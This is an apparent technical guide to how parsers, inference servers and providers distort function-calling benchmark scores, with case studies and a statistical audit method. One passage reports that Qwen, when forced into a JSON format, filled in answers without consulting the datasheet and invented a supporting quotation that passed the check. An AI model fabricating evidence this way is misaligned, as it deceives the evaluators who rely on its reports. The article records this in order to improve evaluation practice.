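Llama's low score in prompt mode is also weak evidence that the text format hurts it. The model scored 12% on a second task, where it produced only five turns, but made a valid call on all six problems that Tang and Zheng took from the programming benchmark HumanEval. The rejections are much firmer evidence because they occurred on all three tasks, as one would expect from a check that runs before the model sees the prompt.

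Other servers handled the same request differently. llama.cpp accepted it for Phi-3 and Gemma-3-270m, with the same model files that Ollama had rejected. vLLM, a widely used server for larger installations, rejected it for both models tested until the researchers turned on tool use and chose a parser. SGLang, a similar server, accepted the request but returned the call as ordinary text unless the operator had chosen a parser.

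Even with a parser turned on, vLLM returned no calls for either of the two models. The smallest Qwen model had written its call as JSON in a code fence, and the parser missed it. Phi-3 had written only prose.

These results apply to particular versions, and a later release of Ollama may accept other models. The misleading log entry is also a fault in one piece of test software. Tang and Zheng point out that BFCL's own software has separate categories for errors and empty replies.

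### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Tool calls can also disappear when the server accepts the request. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Kimi K2's results outside Moonshot's own service. The test uses 4,000 requests and checks whether each call fits the schema of a tool in the request.

| Server | Replies with a call | Calls that fit the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 1,286 |
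| vLLM before the fixes | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM after the fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 |

The engineer who ran the test found three faults, the most damaging of which was in the prompt. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template only the options that the template's code names, and Kimi's code did not name the option that adds the marker for the model's turn. vLLM dropped the option without warning. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of replying. When the engineer built the prompt separately and sent it directly to the model, most of the failures disappeared.

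The second fault was in the conversation history. vLLM turned empty messages into a list, and the template inserted that list into the prompt as code.

Only the third fault was in the parser. It expected identifiers such as `functions.search:2` and split them at the full stop to find the function's name. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser crashed and discarded a valid call.

The post reports that only 218 calls out of more than 1,200 were initially "successfully parsed". The parser probably lost far fewer than the thousand calls this wording suggests, because correcting the prompt removed most of the failures, so in most cases the model hadn't written a call. The post doesn't count the parser's failures separately.

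Moonshot's service had an advantage in this test. The model wrote the short identifiers partly because it had seen similar ones in the conversation history. According to the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot AI's documentation of the test, the identifiers in that history came from Moonshot's own service, which renames them before the model sees them. Other servers passed them on unchanged. Moonshot has since corrected the identifiers in the test data.

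After the fixes, vLLM returned about as many calls as Moonshot's service, but 318 of them did not fit the schema. Some were calls to tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but not in the current request. Moonshot prevents such calls with constrained decoding, so its perfect schema score is due to both the model and the service.

### The same model at different providers

Moonshot runs this test on companies that host Kimi K2. It compares each company's replies with those from Moonshot's own service and calculates an F1 score for whether both make a function call on the same requests. The table shows some of the results from 15 November 2025 for the September version of the model.

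| Provider or server | F1 | Replies with a call | Share of calls that fit the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 1,453 | 100% |
| SGLang | 80% or more | 1,269 | 73.1% |
| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Moonshot considers 80% acceptable because its own service averaged only 84% in repeated tests. The model generates its words partly at random, so it doesn't always make the same decision.

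The F1 score can be turned into a number of shared calls. If P is the number of replies with a call from the provider, M the number from Moonshot, and T the number of requests on which both made a call, then

F1 = 2T / (P + M).

For Nebius, T is 0.506 × (644 + 1,274) / 2, or about 485, so Nebius returned a call on only 38% of the requests where Moonshot's service did. For Groq, the share is 63%, but every call it returned fits the schema, so a developer who looked only at the last column would have ranked Groq among the best.

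Providers can also return too many calls. Chutes returned a call on 3,657 of 4,000 requests to Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of the model, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot. On a benchmark with irrelevance items, where no function fits the request, the model would seem too quick to call functions if tested through Chutes, and the September version would seem cautious if tested through Nebius.

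These figures measure each provider's agreement with Moonshot, not the accuracy of its model. Moonshot sells access to the same model and so competes with the companies it tests. The figures also don't isolate the parser's effect, because a provider may use a different template, other settings or a compressed copy of the model. Moonshot's later account, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, attributes many of the odd benchmark scores reported for Kimi K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's newer tests, released with Kimi K2.6, check these settings first and still include the function-calling test.

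### Calls that Qwen planned but did not write

Reasoning can also prevent a call in native mode even when the parser does not misread the surrounding text. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, running on a vLLM server, look up 25 values in the datasheets of electronic components, three times each. The model read the datasheets through several tools and had to submit each answer with a final function call.

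| Result | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values out of 25, in each round | 23, 19, 15 | 25, 24, 24 |
| Runs that ended in an error, in each round | 1, 6, 10 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Share of runs that ended in an error | 23% | 1.3% |
| Average time per value | 130 seconds | 64 seconds |

With reasoning on, the model would plan the final call inside its reasoning span and then end its turn without writing it. Errors account for 17 of the 18 values it failed to deliver correctly. The single error with reasoning off occurred because the model used up its permitted turns.

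No parser could have recovered the missing calls, because the model planned them but never wrote them. Ye and Lin blame the way vLLM's chat template handles reasoning, and cite a public bug report of the same failure in an older Qwen model. The comparison shows that the model can do the task, but it doesn't prove that the server was at fault, because turning reasoning off also changes what the model writes. Ye and Lin did not test the model on a different server with reasoning enabled.

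Some providers don't allow tool calling and reasoning at the same time. When the open models described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) came out, providers offered only one or the other with them. An evaluator who used these providers could not have measured how well the models call functions after reasoning.

During development, Ye and Lin asked for the final answer in a fixed JSON format. vLLM enforced that format from the first token, which blocked the token that opens a function call. Qwen filled in the answer without opening the datasheet and invented a quotation to support it. The values were right, so every final answer passed the check, and Ye and Lin noticed the problem only because they logged every tool call. With Anthropic's models, the same setting applied only to the last turn and left the tools usable.

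The same server can also change between two tests. After an update, Qwen3.6-27B could still call functions with short definitions, but when the definition was long, it repeated a single token until it reached the length limit. The server continued to report success.

### Calls that DeepSeek-R1 wrote as text

Sometimes the model writes a call, but the server returns it as ordinary text. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports this problem in a study of how six models respond when a tool breaks. The study took its tasks from BFCL's multi-turn conversations and ran all the models in native mode through a single gateway. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote calls into its message text in an average of 1.8 turns per trial, or about 430 turns over its 240 trials.

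None of these calls ran. In this set-up, a reply without a structured call also ends the model's turn, and the next user message follows. A call written as text could therefore end the turn before the model had finished the user's task.

Kraishan kept DeepSeek-R1 in the results, did not convert its text into calls, and listed the problem as a limitation. The main measure of recovery reduces the effect of lost calls, because it compares a model's final state after a fault with its final state in a run without one, and calls could get lost in both runs. DeepSeek-R1 recovered in 38.9% of the paired trials, and DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, recovered in 42.1%. Lost calls could account for this gap, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps a model recover.

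Kraishan would have to run the trials again with software that recognises DeepSeek's notation, because re-scoring the stored replies with a better parser would not repair the results. Once a call has failed to run, the conversation continues without its output, which might have changed what the model did next.

ToolFailBench counts tool calls written as text as skipped tools. Soni lists several notations that the judges should treat this way, including calls between tags. Some servers turn such tags into structured calls, so the same reply could pass on one server and count as a skipped tool on another.

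When Ye and Lin tried to run a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on vLLM, the server rejected every request because the parser required special tokens that the model's vocabulary lacked.

### Does native mode give higher scores?

In the 2024 GitHub discussion *Why Does Function Calling Lower Model Accuracy on Berkeley Leaderboard?*, a user asked why OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-Preview had an overall accuracy of 85.65 on BFCL in prompt mode but 79.65 in native mode. Native mode might be expected to give better results, because developers train many models to use a particular call format. The only reply suggests that some native interfaces did not support several calls at once, so a model could do well on simple items but score zero on parallel ones. In prompt mode, the model only had to follow the written instructions.

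That explanation still fits some models. Sassella and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored zero on all of BFCL's parallel items, which they attribute to a known fault in its response format. The zero lowered the model's BFCL average but does not measure whether the model could work out which calls to make.

In the same tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B scored higher in prompt mode in every category. GPT-5 nano did better in prompt mode on single-turn items but much better in native mode on multi-turn conversations. The researchers attribute its lower single-turn score in native mode to direct answers like the one to the quadratic equation. If so, the parser did not cause the gap.

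*Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) also supports using prompt mode for small models. It reports that they choose tools more accurately when the tools are described in ordinary instructions rather than with special tokens, and attributes errors to the rigid native formats.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), a newer comparison that does not use BFCL, reports better results in native mode. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on tasks about tables was 0.46 when it wrote calls as plain text and 0.63 with the native interface. Llama-3.1-8B reached its call limit in 61% of attempts at these tasks with plain text and in 8% with the native interface. GPT-4o's intent score on SLOT-BIRD was also much higher in native mode.

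When Johnson and colleagues replaced structured calls with plain text, accuracy rose by 26.1 points for open-weight models and by 10.6 points for closed ones. They ran all the open-weight models through one company, Together, and the closed models through their developers' own services. The open-weight models may have gained more because they are worse at writing structured calls, because Together's server handled their calls less well, or both. Running the same open-weight models through a second provider would help to tell these explanations apart.

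## How to audit a parser's effect

An evaluator who suspects that a parser is distorting a score can measure by how much. The audit has six steps:

1. Save every raw reply, along with the server's logs.
2. Test the parser on replies with a known correct reading.
3. Re-score the saved replies with at least one other parser.
4. Read a random sample of parsed and unparsed replies from each model.
5. Use the sample to estimate missed and false calls, then correct the score.
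6. Collect new replies only if the problem arose before the reply, for example in the prompt or the server.

### Saving the replies

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments, recommends keeping full logs of what the model received and wrote, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompt templates and the settings. Without these details, the logs may be impossible to interpret. The guidance doesn't cover agents that use tools, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them too.

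In prompt mode, an evaluator can re-score a reply from its text alone. In native mode, the server has already parsed the reply, and the text its parser misread may be lost. An evaluator who runs the server can log the model's output before parsing and the full prompt that the chat template produced.

Commercial providers often return only the parsed result, so the evaluator should save the whole response, including error codes, the `finish_reason` field and the number of generated tokens. If a response contains neither text nor a call but the provider counted 300 tokens, the server removed something, which could be a call or just hidden reasoning.

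Some evaluation software can generate replies and score them in separate steps. *Scoring Workflow*, part of UK AISI's documentation for its Inspect software, explains how to collect replies without scoring them and apply any scorer to the log later. If the log already has scores, Inspect keeps them alongside the new ones by default.

### Testing the parser on known answers

The evaluator can take 50 expected calls from the benchmark and have a short program write each one in ten ways, which gives 500 test replies with known answers. The set also needs replies that contain no call. The table lists some useful cases and what a tolerant parser should return.

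| Test reply | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The call alone, in the prescribed format | The call |
| The call in JSON, in a code fence or between tags | The call |
| The call after a page of reasoning | The call |
| A rejected draft, then a final call | Only the final call |
| Two calls that the user asked for | Both calls |
| A text argument with brackets, quotation marks or a line break in it | The call, with the text unchanged |
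| A function definition copied from the prompt | No call |
| A refusal that quotes a call | No call |
| An ordinary answer in JSON with a field called `name` | No call |

A strict parser should return no call for the second and third cases, and the test confirms that it is strict in the way its documentation describes. The evaluator should decide how to treat doubtful cases, such as a call without its closing parenthesis, before looking at any model's score.

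These tests show which formats a parser can handle, but not how often a model uses them. A parser that fails half the tests may still score a model correctly if the model always writes calls in the prescribed format.

The evaluator should rerun the tests after every change to the parser, because repairs can introduce new errors. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes one such case from its own study of safety benchmarks. For one model, the first extractor found an answer in only 44% of replies and counted the rest as wrong. While repairing a different fault, Li and colleagues added a scorer that looked up only the most probable next tokens. If the answer tokens were not among these, the measured effect of rewording a question became exactly zero. They noticed this only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores, and they now call for running a specific test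 and inspecting the output after each repair.

A parser can also fit one set of replies too closely. NAAIMES advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on different items from those they use for the final score. The same precaution makes sense for parsers, so an evaluator who adds formats to a parser after reading some replies should check the new version on other replies.

### Why re-scoring isolates the parser

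Suppose a strict parser gives a model 62.0% on 1,000 saved replies and a tolerant one gives it 68.4%. The replies and the checker are the same, so the parser accounts for the whole difference of 6.4 points.

Suppose the evaluator explains the format more clearly in the prompt, collects 1,000 new replies, and gets 71.0% with the strict parser. The evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the model followed the format more often, chose better functions or scored higher by chance.

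Generating new replies can change many individual results even when the total score hardly moves. When Shahriar and Mastoi switched Qwen2.5-1.5B from greedy decoding to sampling, its score rose only from 75 to 79 out of 100, but 15 prompts went from success to failure and 19 from failure to success. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, a change in decoding raised one model's score by 40 points on 500 questions, improving 237 results and worsening 37.

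An evaluator who does need new replies can apply both parsers to both sets. The table continues the invented example.

| Replies | Strict parser | Tolerant parser |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 62.0% | 68.4% |
| New prompt | 71.0% | 73.0% |

The choice of parser now changes the score by only 2.0 points instead of 6.4. With the tolerant parser, the new prompt raises the score by 4.6 points instead of 9.0, so about half of the original gain came from replies that were easier to parse. The evaluator can rerun the old prompt unchanged to see how much of the remaining gain could be chance. This is still necessary at temperature zero, where NAAIMES warns that replies can vary, for example with how a provider groups requests.

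Re-generation is the right method when a better parser would have no call to recover, such as when the server rejected the request or the length limit cut off the reply. It is also necessary when a lost call changed the later turns of a conversation.

### A worked correction

In this example, a model answers 1,000 items that all require a call. The parser and checker mark 620 replies correct and 200 wrong, and the parser finds no call in the other 180. The reported score is 62.0%, and a perfect parser could produce a score anywhere from 62.0% to 80.0%.

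The evaluator reads a random sample of 100 of the 180 unparsed replies, then multiplies each count by 1.8 to estimate the total for all 180.

| What the reply contains | In the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 45 | 81 |
| Wrong call | 15 | 27 |
| Direct answer | 25 | 45 |
| Refusal | 10 | 18 |
| Reply cut off | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 180 |

Only the 81 correct calls change the score, which becomes

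(620 + 81) / 1,000 = 70.1%.

The parser also missed an estimated 27 wrong calls, for 108 missed calls in all. If the 820 calls it found are all real, it missed about 12% of the calls the model wrote. The wrong calls would have failed even if parsed, but the evaluator should count them to measure how often the parser fails.

The 45% in the sample is an estimate. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion is 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about 9.8 percentage points. Since the unparsed replies are only 18% of the total, the margin on the corrected score is

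0.18 × 9.8 ≈ 1.8 points.

This treats the 100 replies as a small sample from a very large group, when the evaluator has actually read more than half of the group. The finite-population correction allows for this by multiplying the margin by

√((180 − 100) / (180 − 1)) ≈ 0.67.

The margin falls to about 1.2 points, which gives a range of 68.9% to 71.3%. The margin would be zero if the evaluator read all 180 replies.

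A margin of 1.2 points applies to the model's score on these 1,000 items. If the evaluator claims that the model would score about 70% on other items of the same kind, the margin rises to about 3.1 points, because it must also account for the choice of items.

### Subtracting false calls

The corrected score of 70.1% assumes that the parser read the other 820 replies correctly. To check this, the evaluator also reads 100 of the 620 replies marked correct. Suppose that in three of them the model quoted the expected call in a refusal, or wrote it as a draft and then rejected it. That suggests about 19 undeserved passes among the 620, and the score falls to

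(620 − 18.6 + 81) / 1,000 = 68.2%.

The parser can make the opposite mistake in the 200 replies marked wrong, by extracting a bad draft instead of a correct final call. If the evaluator reads 100 of these replies and finds two such cases, about four of the 200 should have been marked correct, and the score rises to 68.6%.

The number of false calls is much harder to estimate precisely than the number of missed calls. For three cases in 100, the 95% Wilson interval, which works well for small proportions, runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. Across 620 replies, that means 6 to 53 undeserved passes, or 0.6 to 5.3 points. Even if the evaluator found none in 100, the upper limit would be 3.7%, or about 2.3 points.

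The evaluator can reduce this uncertainty without much more reading by sampling mainly parsed replies that contain other text besides the call. A reply that consists only of a well-formed call is very unlikely to be a false call.

Items where no call is right need separate samples, because there a missed call raises the score and a false call lowers it.

### Why each model needs its own sample

An evaluator can make a comparison worse by measuring the parser's errors on one model and applying the result to the others to save time on hand-labelling.

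*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for correcting scores from an imperfect grader, which also works for a parser and checker:

corrected score = (reported score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of truly correct replies that receive credit, and specificity is the share of truly incorrect replies that do not. In the worked example, before false calls are subtracted, sensitivity is 620 / 701, or 88.4%, and specificity is 100%. The formula gives 0.62 / 0.884, which is again 70.1%.

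Suppose a second model scores 66.0% and always writes calls that the parser can read. Its score needs no correction, so the first model is really about four points better. If the evaluator applied the first model's sensitivity to both, the second would rise to 74.6% and appear 4.5 points ahead.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem with language models used as graders. It scores each grader by adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting one, so a perfect grader gets 1 and a useless one gets 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B. In that subject, one comparison that used the same error rates for both models confidently favoured the wrong one.

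Fiedler recommends checking the grader's quality on each model before sharing a correction across models. This check needs labels for every model, so sharing the correction saves much less labeling than hoped. The correction formula also becomes unstable as its denominator approaches zero, so a very poor parser needs repair rather than a statistical correction.

Human labelers also make mistakes, so the evaluator should write down the rules for each label, hide the automatic verdict from the labelers, and have two people label at least part of the sample. Berriche and colleagues did this with 120 deliberately difficult replies, and their two annotators agreed on 99.2% of them before discussing the rest. Annotators may disagree more often about function calls if the rules don't cover drafts and damaged calls.

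### Comparing two parsers on the same replies

If two parsers read the same replies, each reply has two results, one from each parser. The table uses invented counts that give the scores of 62.0% and 68.4%.

| | Correct with tolerant parser | Not correct with tolerant parser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with strict parser | 614 | 6 |
| Not correct with strict parser | 70 | 310 |

The parsers lead to the same result on 924 replies. Only the other 76, called discordant pairs, affect the difference in score, which is (70 − 6) / 1,000, or 6.4 points.

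McNemar's test asks whether such an imbalance could easily arise by chance. If neither parser tended to give higher scores, each discordant reply would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the test to compare two scoring methods for one model. With b and c as the two discordant counts, the formula is

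χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Here the statistic is 63² / 76, or about 52. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so the imbalance is far too large to attribute to luck.

The formula is an approximation that needs a reasonable number of discordant pairs. The library *evalci* (2026) uses it for 25 or more such pairs and calculates the exact coin-toss probability for fewer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example in which a new method corrects eight of 20 items and introduces an error in another. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to one in nine fair tosses is 20 / 512, or 3.9%. The calculation excludes the 11 items on which the methods agree.

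The evaluator should also report a margin of error for the difference, since a test result doesn't show how large the effect is. In the example, the difference is 6.4 points and the 95% margin is about 1.7. That margin relies on pairing the two scores for each reply. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of replies would give a margin of 4.2, and about six times as many replies would be needed for the same precision. Pairing usually helps less when comparing two models, because they disagree more often. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a median efficiency gain of 2.15 times across 40 pairs.

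For the 1,000 saved replies, the difference is exactly 6.4 points, so no test is needed. McNemar's test helps to judge whether the parsers would also differ on other replies of the same kind, but it doesn't show which parser is right. If the tolerant parser extracted quoted calls from refusals and the checker passed them, the test would count those errors in the parser's favour. Reading the 76 discordant replies would settle this in an afternoon. It would not reveal errors that both parsers make, so the random sample is still necessary.

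A parser changes a ranking only if it affects some models more than others, so the evaluator should make this table for every model and compare the differences.

### An audit of four tool-calling benchmarks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* compares automatic verdicts with human judgment on four tool-calling benchmarks. Three experts read the full records of 496 task attempts and decided whether the model had done what the user wanted. This took 89 hours in total, or almost 11 minutes per attempt.

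| Benchmark | How it scores | Model tested | Tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final database state and checks on the text | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model checks claims in the answer | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL version 4 | Parsed calls and state of a simulated system | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model judges the whole attempt | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
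| Total | | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

These rates include errors from every part of the evaluation, such as wrong reference answers and overly strict checks, and the paper does not report how many a parser caused. In a set of 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, the benchmark marked 25 as failed, 20 for a wrong final state and five for a turn with an empty response. Either result could occur because the parser missed a call or because the model did the wrong thing or nothing.

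The printed examples come from stages after parsing. In one τ²-Bench task, the user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The model correctly answers $708, but the benchmark searches the text for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. In another, the user wants to return two orders and the model transfers the user to a human without starting a return. The expected database state is unchanged, so the model passes. Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-Bench, eight were undeserved failures and three undeserved passes.

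The researchers also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If every task had the same 69% chance of passing in each run, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points, so the results on individual tasks must have varied a lot from run to run.

In each run, the model produced new attempts, and the judging model wrote new criteria for each task before giving its verdict. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these two changes. To do so, they would need to have the judge repeatedly re-score one saved set of attempts.

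They tested only one model on each benchmark, so the error rates don't show whether any ranking would change. Their new benchmark provides some evidence on that.

#### Tool-Veritas

Tool-Veritas has tasks in 16 areas, such as files, banking and calendars. After each turn, fixed rules check whether the required change was made, for example whether a calendar entry exists. A separate language model judges only qualities that rules can't capture, such as whether the tested model explained its actions properly, and it can't overturn a failed check. If a call fails, the tested model may correct it, and the benchmark records successes after a correction separately from first-attempt successes.

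The researchers tested six models on 70 tasks each. The benchmark's verdict matched the experts' on 401 of the 420 attempts, or 95.5%. The other 19 were all attempts that the experts accepted and the benchmark marked as failures.

The errors affected some models more than others. The benchmark passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 tasks and MiniMax M3 on 62, while the experts passed each on 66. The benchmark also put GLM-5 four tasks ahead of GPT-4o mini, but the experts rated those two equal as well. An evaluator who looked only at the 95.5% would miss this, which is another reason to label a sample for each model.

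The 95.5% agreement is higher than on the four older benchmarks, but the tasks and most of the models are different, so the researchers present it as support for the design, not as a direct comparison. Checking the final state doesn't remove the parser's influence, because a call the parser misses never runs and so never changes the state.

#### Harness Lab

The researchers used software called Harness Lab for the audit. It runs seven families of benchmarks with their original scoring code, saves the raw output, logs and score files, and records the versions of the code and data. For BFCL, it also shows the first turn that failed and the type of error. It stores human verdicts separately so they never overwrite the official ones.

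The software can match two runs task by task and list which tasks passed in both, in only one or in neither. The counts for McNemar's test come from this list.

Harness Lab can also rerun failed tasks and merge the new results into the old score. This is reasonable if a network error caused the failure. If the model caused it, rerunning only the failed tasks can raise the score but never lower it, so the evaluator should report these retries. The paper says that Harness Lab, the Tool-Veritas files and the audit records will be released.

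### Language models as parsers

A language model used as a parser can find calls in formats that nobody anticipated and can often tell a draft from a final decision. It can also make errors that ordinary parsers don't. If the tested model's reply contains `p=60`, the parser may write `p=0.6` because a probability can't exceed one, and the tested model then gets credit for a correction it didn't make.

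Berriche and colleagues forbade such corrections when they used GPT-5.4 as an extractor, but their prompt also contained the correct answer because the same request covered extraction and grading. For function calls, separating the two is safer, because the extractor then receives only the reply, and BFCL's ordinary checker can compare the result with the expected call.

A random sample is a good first check of an extractor, but it contains few difficult cases. Berriche and colleagues found no errors in 80 randomly chosen decisions, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to 4.6%. They found seven errors in 120 difficult replies, where GPT-5.4 had either found no answer or disagreed with a regular expression. In some of these errors, GPT-5.4 accepted an answer that the model had not settled on, and in others it missed an answer hidden by stray text.

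High overall agreement can also hide a problem in one part of a benchmark. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on nearly all verdicts, but much less often on a set of true-or-false questions. GPT-5.4's instructions for that set specified the wrong answer format, and the researchers corrected this error before calculating the scores.

A second language model can help find errors, but it should not be the only check. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal reasoning, had GPT-4o review 100 extracted answers. GPT-4o flagged five, of which human review found one clearly wrong and one ambiguous. In the clear error, the tested model had revised part of its answer midway and the extractor had kept the old version, much like a parser that returns a rejected draft. The paper's estimate that extraction was 98% to 99% accurate may be too high, because it counts only errors that GPT-4o flagged.

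For function calls, an evaluator can add two tests that take little effort. The first is to put deliberate mistakes into replies, such as a wrong number or a missing argument, and check that the extractor doesn't fix them. The second is to use a program to search the original reply for every extracted value. If a value isn't there, the extractor may have invented it or silently corrected a mistake, although differences in formatting will cause some false alarms.

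To save money, an evaluator might use the language-model extractor only on replies that the ordinary parser can't parse. This recovers missed calls but leaves every false call in place, so it can raise scores only on items that need a call. The evaluator should also keep the extractor's version, prompt and output, because an update to the extractor can change the scores of models that haven't changed.

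### What to publish

Readers need enough information to tell how much of a score depends on the parser. The table shows what a report on the invented model could contain.

| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Parser | Link to the code and its exact version |
| Mode | Prompt mode, with the full prompt and server settings |
| Scoring policy | Unparsed replies count as wrong |
| Unparsed replies | 180 of 1,000 (18.0%) |
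| Types of unparsed reply, from a sample of 100 | 45% correct call, 15% wrong call, 25% direct answer, 10% refusal, 5% cut off |
| Score with strict parser | 62.0% |
| Score with tolerant parser | 68.4% |
| Score corrected by hand | 68.6%, from samples of 100 unparsed, 100 passed and 100 failed replies |

In native mode, the first entry should name the server and its parser, or the provider and the date of the test if the parser is not public. Berriche and colleagues recommend giving the exact model identifier and time of the run for any closed model, because a provider can change the model without changing its name.

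An audit should report the rate of unparsed replies and the scores separately for each model. An average rate of 5% across ten models could mean 5% for each, or 50% for one and none for the rest. The audit should also give separate figures for items where the correct response is to make no call.

If the licence and users' privacy allow it, the evaluator should also publish the raw replies and the hand labels. Other researchers can then apply their own parsers without paying to run the models again.
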